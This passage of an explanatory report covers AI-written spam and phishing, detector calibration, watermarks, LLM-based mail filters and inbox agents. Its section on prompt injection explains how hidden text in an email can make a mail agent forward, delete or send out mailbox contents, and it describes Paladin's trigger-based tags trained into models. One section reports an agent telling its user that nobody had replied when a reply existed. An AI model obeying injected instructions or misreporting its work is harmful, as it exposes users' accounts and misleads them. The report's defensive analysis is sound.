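Benchmarks also give little evidence of how well detectors work on email. *RAID* (2024) tested 12 detectors on about 6.2 million generated texts, with 11 kinds of alteration such as misspellings, synonyms and invisible spaces. The texts included news, recipes and poetry, but no email.

Whether a translated message counts as machine-written is debatable. If a supplier writes an email in Polish and has a language model translate it, the English wording comes entirely from the model, but the supplier decided what to say. A detector that flags the English version is correct about the wording, but the recipient learns nothing useful about the sender.

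### A study of mail that Barracuda caught

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, dealt with many of these problems by studying a large collection of messages instead of individual ones. They were from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda Networks, which sells an email filter. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, calls their work the first academic study to measure AI's role in spam and phishing.

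The researchers had hundreds of thousands of malicious or unsolicited emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They had no record of how the emails were written, so they used the dates to identify false positives. People almost certainly wrote nearly all email text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a detector that flagged an email from that period was almost certainly wrong. The researchers also had language models generate a varied set of emails to check how well the detectors recognised machine-written text.

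The researchers calibrated three existing detection methods in this way and ran them on the whole collection. All three showed machine-written email increasing steadily after ChatGPT appeared. Using the most precise method, the researchers estimated that language models wrote at least about 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages in April 2025.

Greenberg reports in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* that the AI-written share of spam rose gradually until early 2024, jumped in March 2024 and fluctuated from July that year. The AI-written share of business email compromise had already spiked to just over a tenth in July 2023 and was only slightly higher in April 2025. The study counted messages, not senders, so a few large spammers could have caused the March 2024 jump by changing how they wrote.

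Greenberg also applies the 51% to all malicious and spam email, but the study found that share only for spam. Its figure for business email compromise was less than a third of that.

#### Polish, variants and urgency

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* reports that the machine-written emails were more formal and linguistically sophisticated than the human-written ones and had fewer grammatical errors. The detector may have produced part of this difference, because a detector that responds to smooth, formal text will pick out smooth, formal emails.

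Some of the spam consisted of reworded versions of the same message. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers send several versions to find out which works best, but a spammer who only wanted to avoid fingerprinting would also reword messages. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Hao says attackers mainly use AI to evade spam filters and reduce errors. That is a reasonable inference, but the researchers saw only the emails and had no evidence from the senders about why they wrote several versions or whether they compared the results.

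The machine-written emails were not significantly more or less urgent than the human-written ones. The senders seem to have used language models to improve their English while keeping their old tactics.

#### Mail that the filter missed

The collection contains only mail that Barracuda had caught. If machine-written spam gets past the filter more often than other spam, the study understates the machine-written share of the spam that people see, possibly by a lot.

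As a hypothetical example, suppose the filter caught 99% of human-written spam and 90% of machine-written spam, and 51% of the spam it caught was machine-written. Machine-written spam would then make up about 53% of all spam sent, so the study's estimate would be nearly right, but it would make up about 92% of the spam that reached inboxes. If the filter caught both kinds equally well, the share would be 51% of the spam sent, caught and delivered.

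Barracuda says most of the email in the average junk folder is probably machine-written. The data support this claim better than they support any claim about inboxes, but they come from one company's customers, most of whom are in countries where English is widely spoken.

### From flagged messages to a true share

To see how researchers can correct a detector's count, let p be the true share of machine-written messages in a collection. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written messages that the detector flags. The false positive rate here is the share of human-written messages that it flags, whether or not anybody wanted them. The flagged messages include some of each kind:

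observed rate = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

Solving for p gives

p = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and it flags 4,250 of 10,000 spam emails, or 42.5%. The true share is then

p = (0.425 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.50

The collection contains 5,000 machine-written emails, of which the detector flagged 4,000. It also flagged 250 of the 5,000 human-written ones.

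The raw count is too low in this example, but it is usually too high when a collection contains little machine-written text. The word-frequency method in *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* estimated an average AI share of 14.9% for human-written texts and 88.8% for AI-written texts. A collection with a raw average of 15% might therefore contain no machine-written text.

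The correction is accurate only if the two rates are. Spam may have changed since 2022 in ways that produce more false positives, and newer language models may be harder to detect. The table shows how much such changes would affect the result. The detector rates are again invented, and the flagged shares were chosen so that the first row comes close to the study's two estimates.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Spam, 42.5% flagged | Business email compromise, 15.5% flagged |
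|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 10% | 46% | 8% |
| 70% | 5% | 58% | 16% |

If the detector's false positive rate were really 10%, the study's 51% estimate for spam would fall only slightly, while its 14% estimate for business email compromise would fall by almost half. The 14% estimate is therefore less reliable, unless the false positive rate was very low.

A researcher who doesn't know a detector's true positive rate can still calculate the minimum share of machine-written messages by setting the rate in the formula to 100%, the highest possible value. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) applies the same reasoning to single words. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with the 33% expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend. The minimum share of abstracts written with some help from a language model is therefore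 (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 25%. Using several such words together can raise the minimum.

Another method skips the flags altogether. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) first measures how often words occur in known human-written and known machine-written texts. These frequencies give each document x a probability P(x) if a person wrote it and Q(x) if a model did. If a share α of the collection is machine-written, the probability of the document is

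(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)

A program then finds the value of α that makes the whole collection most probable. The researchers tested the method on mixtures with a known α. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that this approach is more stable and accurate than classifying each document.

### Why the same detector can't block single messages

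The formula gives the number of wrong flags but does not identify them. Suppose a firm runs the detector from the first example on 10,000 incoming emails, of which 500 are machine-written.

| | Emails | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 500 | 400 |
| Human-written | 9,500 | 475 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **875** |

The detector flags 8.75% of the mail, and the formula gives (0.0875 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 5%, which is the correct share. But people wrote 475 of the 875 flagged emails (54%) themselves. If the firm blocked every flagged email, it would lose those 475 and still let through 100 machine-written emails.

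A stricter threshold would reduce the false positives, but the detector would miss more machine-written text. The threshold would have to be very strict, because a false positive rate of 5% is a hundred times the rate at which Gmail put wanted mail in the spam folder in 2015.

### Authorship and intent

A perfect detector would still be a poor spam filter, because honest people use language models too. Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024) points out that a model can help people avoid embarrassing mistakes in a foreign language and follow unfamiliar business etiquette. A firm that blocked machine-written email would lose messages from these people. Yahoo already blocked most of the legitimate machine-written emails in the Teesside test, though the reason is unclear.

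The less machine-written text there is in wanted mail, the more strongly machine authorship suggests spam. Suppose that 51% of spam is machine-written, along with 20% of wanted mail (an invented figure). A spam message is then 51/20, or about 2.6, times as likely to be machine-written as a wanted one. In a mailbox where 45% of the mail is spam, knowing for certain that a model wrote a message would raise the probability that it is spam from 45% to 68%. A filter could count machine authorship as one sign among many, but blocking on that basis alone would be reckless, because about 32% of the blocked messages would be wanted.

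In business email compromise, by contrast, only 14% of the frauds in the study were machine-written. If 20% of wanted mail were machine-written, a payment request from a language model would therefore be slightly less likely to be fraudulent than one written by a person. CybersecAsia quotes a press release in which Asaf Cidon, who co-wrote the study, says that people still write the vast majority of these frauds. A filter that looked for machine-written text would miss most of them.

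If honest senders come to use language models as much as spammers do, knowing that a model wrote an email won't help identify spam either. The biomedical abstracts suggest that some legitimate writing may already be close to that point, though scientists writing for publication probably use models more than people answering a colleague's email do.

Fredrik Heiding, who led the experiment with 101 volunteers, told TechTarget that phishing and marketing emails differ only in intention (*Researchers put LLMs to the test in phishing email experiment*). He was describing an earlier experiment in which some of four language models were good at telling machine-written from human-written email, but all four had difficulty identifying the intent of phishing emails that ChatGPT had written. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about people, who may correctly guess that AI wrote a message but still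 fail to notice that it is a fraud.

### Watermarks and hidden tags

Developers could make detection easier by having their models mark the text. In a common design, the software that runs the model divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list and makes green words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector that knows the lists can count the green words.

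Suppose half the vocabulary is green, so a person uses about 50% green words by chance, while the watermarked model uses 70%. A 200-word email from the model would have about 140 green words, which a person would almost never reach. A 20-word email from the model would have about 14, which a person would reach in about one of every 17 emails of that length. Like other detectors, watermarks therefore work much better on long texts.

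Paraphrasing can also remove a watermark, because it replaces the words that carry it. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* mentions a possible defence, in which the company that runs a model stores the model's outputs and searches them for text with the same meaning as the text being checked. This might catch a paraphrase, but only if the company's own model wrote the original. The company would also have to keep a copy of everything its customers generate.

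Neither defence works well for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters for anyone to download and run. The green-list method changes how the software chooses words, so a spammer who runs the software can leave that step out. The developer can instead train a mark into the parameters, but the spammer can train the model further, which is known as fine-tuning. Pang, Meng and colleagues (2025) note in *Paladin* that this can remove both watermarks and the safety training that makes a model refuse to write phishing.

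Paladin is their attempt to build a mark that survives. It works in three steps:

1. Before releasing a model, the developer trains it on examples in which a phishing request leads to text with a hidden tag. The request acts as the trigger.
2. The training also penalises large changes to the model's parameters and to its answers on other subjects, so the tagged model behaves almost like the original.
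3. Mail filters look for the tag. This is much cheaper than having a language model read every message, and Pang and colleagues report similar accuracy in about 1% of the time.

The researchers tested the open-weight models Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and simulated attackers who fine-tuned them or used prompts to get around their safety training. The paper's abstract reports more than 90% detection accuracy in all scenarios, but its introduction gives 85% for the subtler, "implicit" tags. Even 85% would be useful for a filter that has little other evidence.

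Paladin also avoids the main weakness of AI-text detectors, because it marks phishing instead of all machine-written text. An honest supplier who uses the model to correct an invoice shouldn't trigger the tag. But the difference between phishing and honest email may be hard for a model to learn, because a spear-phishing email can be an ordinary conference invitation to which the sender later adds a harmful link.

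The larger difficulty is getting the tags adopted. A spammer can choose a model without them, and nobody can add a tag to copies of older models that people have already downloaded. The tags also have to stay secret, or spammers will delete them, yet everyone who runs a filter that looks for them has to know what they are. Tags could catch careless spammers who use whatever model is convenient, but would do little against those who check for tags first.

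### Four figures that measure different things

News reports often use figures about automation, AI writing, phishing volume and losses as if they measured the same thing.

| Quantity | Figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automated email | 87% of email, according to Hostinger | Whether a person or a model wrote the text |
| Machine-written spam | At least about 51% of the spam Barracuda caught in April 2025 | The share of spam that filters missed |
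| Phishing volume | About 7.6 billion threats from April to June 2026, according to Microsoft | Who wrote them, and how many succeeded |
| Money lost | More than $10.3 million in reported losses in 2025 from phishing that involved language models | Losses that nobody reported or linked to AI |

#### Automated email

TechRadar reported Hostinger's finding with the headline claim that only 13% of emails "were actually written by humans". The other 87% came from automated systems, but automated mail, such as a shop's receipt, isn't necessarily written by a language model. Hostinger counted mail from personal email providers and low-volume senders as mostly human-written. If it classified mail by sender type, a pitch that an AI agent sent from a personal account would probably count as human-written.

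#### Newer estimates of the machine-written share

The Barracuda data end in April 2025, and nobody appears to have published a newer estimate with the same kind of calibration. Security companies have published several higher or more recent figures:

- Group-IB's *Inbox intelligence* cites an estimate by the training company Hoxhunt that about 50% of phishing emails in late 2025 contained AI-generated content.
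- Chen and colleagues cite an industry report in which 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. The 83% in ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*, which the software company Kaseya took from industry research, may well be the same figure rounded up.
- AutoSPF, a vendor, quotes a 2025 report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, that AI-supported campaigns "reportedly" made up more than 80% of social engineering.

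These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that the share rose from 51% to 83%. Barracuda's figure is for spam, while the others cover phishing or social engineering in general. "Contained AI-generated content" and "showed signs of AI use" could include an email in which a model corrected one sentence, and a campaign can be "AI-supported" if AI helped only with its website. Nobody can apply the correction formula to these figures without a false positive rate measured on mail sent before ChatGPT.

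#### Phishing volume

Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion email phishing threats in the first quarter of 2026. Its *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports about 7.6 billion for the second quarter. A republished copy of a later Microsoft report gives about 7.3 billion for July to September, including nearly 3 billion in September, 41% more than in August.

The quarterly totals fell by 12% during a year in which language models became cheaper and better. Microsoft attributes part of the earlier decline to operations that disrupted phishing services. Neither the fall nor the jump in September shows whether spammers' use of AI changed.

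Proofpoint's counts moved differently from Microsoft's. Poireault (2026), in *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally*, reports that Proofpoint's phishing detections were 1.5 times as high worldwide as a year earlier, and 4.5 times as high in Europe. Proofpoint compared one year with the next, while Microsoft compared quarters within one year, so both could be right. The companies also have different customers, and either count can rise because the filter has improved.

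Business email compromise hardly affects these totals. Microsoft counted 10.7 million such attacks in the first quarter, according to SQ Magazine, or about one for every 780 phishing threats. If these attacks doubled, the overall volume would rise by only about 0.1%.

#### Money lost

Chen and colleagues cite $10.3 million in reported losses from phishing that involved language models in 2025. The true cost is almost certainly far higher, because victims rarely know how a fraudster wrote an email and many never report the loss.

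Even a complete total wouldn't show how much harm AI had added. Some victims would have fallen for a human-written message too, and the fraudsters might have sent one without a language model. Measuring the added loss would require comparing similar frauds with and without AI, through to the payment. The click studies in Braunschweig and with the 101 volunteers made part of that comparison, but they didn't follow recipients past the click.

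## Language models as mail filters and inbox assistants

Knowing that a language model wrote an email reveals little about what the sender wants. Mail companies now also use language models to identify what a message asks the reader to do and check whether the request fits the sender and the circumstances. Because a fraudster who wants money still has to ask for it, rewording is less effective against this approach than against a filter that counts suspicious words.

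### One payment request, step by step

Suppose the café that buys from Harbour Paper gets an email from harbour-paper.example, the fraudster's lookalike domain. The writer thanks the owner for her last order, says the company has changed banks and attaches an invoice for £1,840. The English is plain, there is no deadline, and the message passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC. A filter built around a language model could handle it like this:

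1. The filter gives the model the headers, the text and whatever the mail system knows about the sender.
2. The model identifies the request, a payment into an account the café has never used.
3. It identifies the claimed sender and compares the address with earlier mail. Harbour Paper has always written from a domain without a hyphen.
4. It checks whether the request fits the circumstances. The café paid for its last order two weeks ago.
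5. It returns a label or a score, perhaps with a reason, and the filter delivers the message, adds a warning or quarantines it.

The request and the supplier's name are in the text, but the model can detect the unfamiliar address and the duplicate bill only by comparing the email with the café's past mail. Without that mail, the email would look like an ordinary invoice. If the fraudster had broken into Harbour Paper's real mailbox, the address would match too. A supplier that really had changed banks would send almost the same email, so warning the café to phone Harbour Paper would be better than blocking the message.

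Microsoft's filter sorts fraudulent emails by what the sender wants, such as payroll payments, gift cards or company data, according to Chitrakar (2024) in *Microsoft Ignite*. In *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025) asked several models to justify their verdicts. They found the reasoning good when it appeared, but formatting problems left up to a third of the justifications empty for two of the models.

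### Accuracy and false alarms

In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of the phishing emails, but the test was too small to measure false alarms. Larger tests give a better idea of how often those occur.

In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025, revised 2026) had a language model write six variants of each of 3,300 emails, for a total of 23,100 including the originals. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 72B to label every email as phishing, spam or valid. The phishing score in the table is F1, which combines the share of phishing caught with the share of phishing labels that were correct, and has a maximum of 1.

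| Model | Information it had | Phishing score | Phishing labelled valid | Spam recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Subject and body | 0.893 | 1,190 | 25% |
| Qwen | Also sender, links and attachment names | 0.917 | 882 | 19% |
| Gemini | Subject and body | 0.939 | 33 | 29% |
| Gemini | Also sender, links and attachment names | 0.958 | 13 | 25% |

Gemini missed very little phishing but was more likely to flag valid mail. It labelled 398 valid emails as phishing when given only the text, and 215 when given the extra details. If valid mail made up about a third of the collection, 215 is a false positive rate of roughly 3%, which is far too high for a filter that acts alone.

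The extra details may have helped more than they would in a real inbox. Many of the older emails had lost their links, so the researchers had a model invent new ones. Phishing emails could use only lookalike or made-up domains, while spam and valid mail could use real ones. A classifier that simply recognised real company domains would have gained from that rule.

Both models labelled most of the spam as valid. This is unsurprising, because a single copy of an email rarely shows whether it was unsolicited or sent in bulk. The recipient's habits may be a better guide. Microsoft acknowledges that legitimate bulk mail passes every spam check, and Outlook adjusts its Promotions folder based on how people treat such mail.

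Rewriting the emails lowered Qwen's accuracy, but Gemini's stayed the same or rose by up to two points. This is some evidence that a strong model relies less on wording than the filters in earlier tests did.

#### Setting the threshold

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, examined how to choose a threshold that flags no more than 1% of legitimate mail. They tested two general models and BERT, a small transformer they had trained on mail from the same public collections. They first chose each threshold on a sample of labelled mail, then tried a stricter method.

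| Model | Unwanted mail caught, ordinary threshold | Legitimate mail flagged | Unwanted mail caught, stricter method | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

The stricter method, conformal calibration, compares each new message with 2,000 emails known to be legitimate:

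p = (1 + number of legitimate emails with a score at least as high) / 2,001

The filter flags the message if p is 0.01 or less, which means that at most 19 of the 2,000 legitimate emails looked at least as suspicious. This guarantees an expected false positive rate of at most 1%, but only if future legitimate mail resembles those 2,000 emails.

Claude lost some of its catch rate and GPT-4o lost a great deal because they used so few different scores, 11 for Claude and 10 for GPT-4o. Hundreds of messages therefore shared a score, and a small change in the threshold reclassified all of them at once. Averaging three GPT-4o runs produced 105 different scores and gave a catch rate of 73.2%, with 0.5% of legitimate mail flagged.

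BERT's near-perfect result should be treated with the same caution as the retrained classifiers' scores, because even a simple program could tell which collection an email came from 97.7% of the time. But the two general models' false positive rates show why a 1% target matters. If a firm receives 50,000 emails a day and 1% of them are phishing, a filter that catches 90% of the phishing emails and flags 1% of the rest would flag 450 phishing emails and 495 legitimate ones.

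### What Google and Microsoft run

Both companies say their filters use language models. Neither appears to have published what share of mail the models process or how much wanted mail they flag.

Google announced in December 2024, in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, that it had trained a language model on phishing, malware and spam for Gmail. Android Central's *Gmail now uses a new AI model* quotes Google's claim that this model "alone blocks 20% more spam than before". Like the 38% Google claimed for RETVec, this figure can't describe Gmail's filter as a whole. Google also described a second model that works "like a supervisor", checking hundreds of signals after other defences flag a message as risky.

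Microsoft has used a language model against business email compromise since 2024, alongside its older filters. Chitrakar credited it with blocking 140,000 such emails a day. Cohen (2025) reported in *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish* that a similar model had been used against phishing since April 2025 and blocked a million emails a day. By February 2026, Microsoft (2025) had launched an agentic system that grades emails customers report as phishing and explains its verdicts in ordinary language. In April, Da Gama Henriquez and Shaikh (2026) wrote in *Announcing Public Preview* that the company applies generative and agentic AI "across the email protection stack".

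Microsoft reported 99.995% accuracy for the model against business email compromise but gave no false positive rate, which makes the figure hard to interpret. If one message in 20,000 were such a fraud, a filter that never flagged anything would be equally accurate. The reported volumes also differ. A rate of 140,000 a day is 12.6 million a quarter, but Microsoft counted 10.7 million attacks in the first quarter of 2026, so either the attacks became rarer or the company counts them differently.

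### Why cheap checks come first

*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) compares the cost and speed of classifying email with current models. Three language models cost between $0.03 and $0.10 per 1,000 messages and took 1.0 to 1.3 seconds per message. Jev, a model that returns only a decision and a confidence value, cost $0.015 per 1,000 messages and took 0.6 seconds per message.

Their accuracy results are less useful, because the models saw only details such as the sender, subject, length and number of spelling mistakes. Without the body, a model can't judge what the email is asking for. Even Jev, which did best, flagged 290 of 760 legitimate emails.

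Google says in *Our fight against fraud* that it blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. If unwanted mail is 45% of the total, as in Kaspersky's figures, a provider of this size receives about 33 billion messages a day. The table uses the prices and speeds of the three language models to compare reading every message with reading only the 1% that cheaper checks leave in doubt.

| | Every message | The doubtful 1% |
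|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 33 billion | 330 million |
| Cost a day | $1.1 million to $3.4 million | $11,000 to $34,000 |
| Messages in progress at any moment | 400,000 to 500,000 | 4,000 to 5,000 |

Reading every message would cost between about $390 million and $1.2 billion a year. A provider with its own chips would pay less than these public prices, but real emails have bodies and would take longer to process. The delay hardly matters, since few people notice an email arriving a second late. The difficulty is having enough computers to read nearly 400,000 messages every second, and more at busy times.

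Errors are another reason to use the model only on doubtful mail. If it read all mail and flagged 0.8% of wanted messages, as Claude did under the stricter method, it would put 144 million wanted messages at risk each day. If it read only doubtful messages and half of them were wanted, the same rate would put 1.3 million at risk. The rate would probably be higher for doubtful mail, but even a rate ten times as high would put only 13 million at risk.

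Cisco (2024) described such an arrangement in its filter. About 90 detectors, which need less computing power than a language model, check for signs such as a request for a password, a disguised address or a sender who rarely writes to the recipient. If they rate an email as highly malicious but with only medium confidence, a language model receives the email and the detectors' findings and returns a verdict. Cisco had previously let such messages through to avoid false positives. It said the model's verdicts matched those of human inspectors "in a high percentage of cases" but gave no number.

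This arrangement may miss a tailored email from an established mailbox, because the email may never look doubtful. A provider could instead send every request for money or new bank details to the model, however harmless the rest of the message looks.

A business can also afford to check much more of its mail than a free service can. Microsoft includes language-model analysis in a plan that costs $2 per user per month. For someone who receives 100 emails a day, having a model read all of them would cost 10 to 30 cents a month at the prices Malik and colleagues measured.

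### How standing instructions change the verdict

An email agent that opens links by itself has to decide which ones are safe. Its developer gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually doesn't see. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested how much these instructions matter by giving 11 models 10 different system prompts and 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. That produced 220,000 decisions on whether to follow a link. These are the averages for six of the prompts:

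| Emphasis of the system prompt | Phishing links accepted | Legitimate links blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance | 30% | 30% |
| Normal workplace routine | 37% | 32% |
| Helpfulness | 40% | 36% |
| None, only the task | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency | 55% | 26% |

GPT-4o-mini varied most, accepting fewer than 1% of the phishing links under the security prompt and 97% under the efficiency prompt. Nobody had attacked the model or hidden anything in the emails. A developer who wanted a brisk assistant for a busy executive could have written the efficiency prompt in good faith.

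Litvak then wrote prompts that told the models to rely mainly on one technical sign of phishing. With the prompt that gave it the best overall results, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate links. But a sender can avoid that sign, and the model caught only 30.1% of the 73 test phishing emails without it. In about a tenth of the misses that came with an explanation, the explanation mentioned something else suspicious but discounted it. GPT-4o-mini also blocked 72 of a separate set of 100 legitimate emails that happened to show the sign.

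Another prompt warned the models about this trick and allowed them to overrule the sign. GPT-4o-mini then caught 76.7% of the difficult emails and blocked 8.2% of legitimate links. With the same prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 67.6% of legitimate links. A company that changes its agent's model therefore needs to retest its existing instructions.

The emails were synthetic, and the models had no authentication results or mailbox history, so the rates don't predict performance in a working mail system. Litvak also left out the more expensive reasoning models. The comparison between prompts is stronger evidence, because each model was given the same emails with every prompt. Litvak concludes that better instructions alone probably can't close the remaining gap, since a model can't determine a domain's age from an email and would need to look it up.

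### Emails that give the assistant orders

A language model receives its instructions and the email it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. In a prompt injection attack, the sender exploits this by including text that the model treats as an instruction.

The harm a prompt injection can do depends on what the model can do. If a filter can answer only "safe" or "malicious", an injection can at worst produce the wrong answer, like any other missed phishing email. An agent with full use of a mailbox can also forward, delete and reply to messages. *Agentic Email* (2026) applies Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" to such agents because they combine untrusted content, sensitive information and a way to communicate with the outside world. Many websites send password resets by email, so control of a mailbox can lead to control of other accounts.

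*Agentic Email* proposes removing one of those three elements. One user gives the agent read-only access and no internet connection, and it writes its draft replies to a plain text file for a person to review. Plain text has no formatting that could hide instructions. These limits make the agent much less useful, and an injected instruction might still distort a summary, but the agent can't send the contents of the mailbox to a stranger.

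Filters can also stop some of these messages before an assistant reads them. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender would look for prompt injections in email. According to O365Reports, Defender examines the whole message, including hidden text and quoted replies, and combines a language model's classification with its existing signals. It treats a detected injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections*, 2026). A sender could try to manipulate Defender's language model too, so limiting what the assistant can do remains the safer protection.

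### Agents that sort the inbox

The volume of pitches that annoyed Sloan and Kafasis has also led some people to stop sorting their own mail. Voorhees wrote in *How Agents Changed The Way I Manage Email* (October 2026) that his earlier struggles with email were nothing compared with that year's "tidal wave of AI-generated pitches".

In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) described his routine in November. Three agents, Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet, each send him a morning summary of his inbox. He also had Muse build a page that lists the emails he has to answer, with deadlines, and the replies he is waiting for. At first he checked the inbox himself too, but after a few months he was comfortable leaving that to the agents. He rejects every reply they draft, because he wants to know what he is telling people and agreeing to.

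One man jokes that his new excuse for not answering someone is "my AI agent didn't flag this for me", which describes a new kind of false positive. People know they should check the spam folder occasionally for wanted messages, but a message that an agent leaves out of a summary may go unread even though it reached the inbox.

Agents can lose messages for ordinary reasons. A guide from Nylas shows developers how to build a sorting agent that sees only the sender, the subject and 200 characters of each email, and archives what it classes as noise. Nylas promises more than 90% accuracy. At 90%, someone who gets 100 emails a day would have ten put in the wrong category, and emails that don't reach their main point until the third sentence would be at particular risk. In *Claude Cowork said nobody replied. The reply was message 28*, Livain (2026) describes how his agent reported that a correspondent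 hadn't answered, because the email search had returned only part of the conversation. The answer was the last of its 28 messages.

Such errors matter less if the user can easily find them. Cal Newport writes in *Why Can’t AI Empty My Inbox?* that his AI tool, Cora, sometimes filters out messages it should have kept. He can find them in its twice-daily briefings, and nothing sent to that address is urgent. After four days away, he had 24 new emails, all relevant.

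Siegler is less likely to notice a mistake now that he no longer checks the inbox, although disagreements between his three agents would reveal some. Other users could look for mistakes by checking hidden messages at random. If one in every 100 hidden messages were wanted, someone who checked 20 a week would have a 95% chance of finding at least one wanted message within 15 weeks.

### When software writes and software reads

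Some senders already expect a machine to read their mail. Tunguz (2026), in *Is This Tomasz's Agent?*, reports emails that begin "Hi, Tomasz or Tomasz's agent". Cloudflare's *Email agent* explains how developers can build an agent that receives and answers email.

A person needs about 29 cents' worth of time to read and dismiss a pitch that cost 3 cents to write, but a model can classify it for a hundredth of a cent or less. Using a model saves the recipient time but gives senders a reason to write for software. Salesforce already advises marketers to put their main offer in the first 100 characters and the most important facts in headings, because AI summaries are more likely to pick them up. Clear headings are harmless and help human readers too. Hidden text that tells the assistant to mark an offer as urgent would be prompt injection. A good deal of flattery and exaggeration written for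 software falls between these two and would be hard for a filter to classify.

Reputation systems could also work less well. They rely on people pressing the spam button, and someone whose agent quietly hides a pitch has no reason to press it. Unless agents report unwanted mail themselves, a sender could send it to thousands of them and keep a complaint rate of zero.

### Whether defence can keep pace

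A large provider sees far more mail than any sender does, and companies also pool what they find. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) draws on 3.8 million emails collected in 13 months through the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition. Google says the Global Signal Exchange, a shared threat database it helped to found, holds more than 1.2 billion signals. Such collections help a filter recognise an already reported domain, link or account, however the email is worded.

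Senders have an advantage because they can try again. If a filter catches 90% of the versions of a message, and each version's chance of passing is independent of the others, a sender who tests 22 versions has a 90% chance of finding at least one that passes. Against a filter that catches 99%, the sender needs about 230 versions for the same chance, which at 3 cents each costs only about $7. Real versions are too similar for their chances to be independent, so the sender would need more of them, and repeated tests from the same accounts could alert the provider.

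A sender who tests a message against a filter also needs to see the result. They can open a mailbox with the same provider and check what arrives, but they can't reproduce the recipient's past mail, suppliers and usual payments. This is Graham's old argument for giving each user a separate filter, and it applies more strongly to a model that compares a request with years of correspondence. The false invoice from harbour-paper.example might reach the inbox in every test and still be caught by the café's filter.

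Microsoft found that low-effort, generic messages made up most of the business email compromise it detected in early 2026, though more careful fraud would also be more likely to escape detection. The claim that AI defence will keep pace is plausible for bulk mail and generic fraud, because a provider can use what it learns from one mailbox to protect the rest. The claim is much weaker for a single message from a supplier's stolen account, where the sender's record is genuine and the fraudster can read the same correspondence as the filter. A first email from a stranger is also difficult to judge, because the mailbox holds no history to compare it with.

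## Text messages, chat apps and social networks

A fraudster can also tell the same story by text message, in a chat app or in a direct message on a social network. These channels differ from email in how much it costs to start writing to people and how much the company carrying the message can see.

| | Email | SMS | Encrypted chat | Direct messages on social networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a message | Almost nothing | Usually a cent or more for a business; often nothing extra on an unlimited phone plan | Nothing for a personal account | Usually nothing |
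| How a sender gets an account | A free mailbox or a cheap domain | A SIM card or a contract with a messaging service | A phone number | An email address or phone number |
| What the operator can read | The whole message | The whole message | Account activity, but not the message | The message, unless the chat is encrypted |
| Who can act on a complaint | The recipient's provider can block the sender; only the sender's own provider can close the account | The carriers and the messaging service | The app's operator | The network's operator |

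WhatsApp and LinkedIn run both the sender's and the recipient's accounts, so they can remove a sender's account. Gmail can only refuse mail from a sender who uses another email provider.

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone number and ask the user to enter it. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell these codes for fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price at $1.02 for WhatsApp, $0.89 for Telegram, $0.11 for LinkedIn and $0.10 for Instagram. Across all platforms, a code cost $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. The researchers attribute high prices in countries such as Japan to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules. When they tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

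The account makes up most of the cost of a free message:

cost per message = price of the account / messages sent before the operator closes it

If WhatsApp closes a $1.02 account after 20 messages, each message costs about 5 cents, which is more than it cost to research and write a tailored email in the Braunschweig study. If the account lasts for 1,000 messages, each costs a tenth of a cent. Better writing lowers the cost per message only if it delays the complaints that get an account closed.

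### SMS and the carrier's filter

A shop that texts its customers usually hires a messaging service, which passes the texts to the customers' phone carriers. A carrier can read an SMS, so it can use much the same evidence as a mail provider. It can block a number that suddenly texts thousands of strangers, or a link that other customers have reported. In Britain and the United States, people can report a text by forwarding it to 7726. Researchers study these reports, as in *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025).

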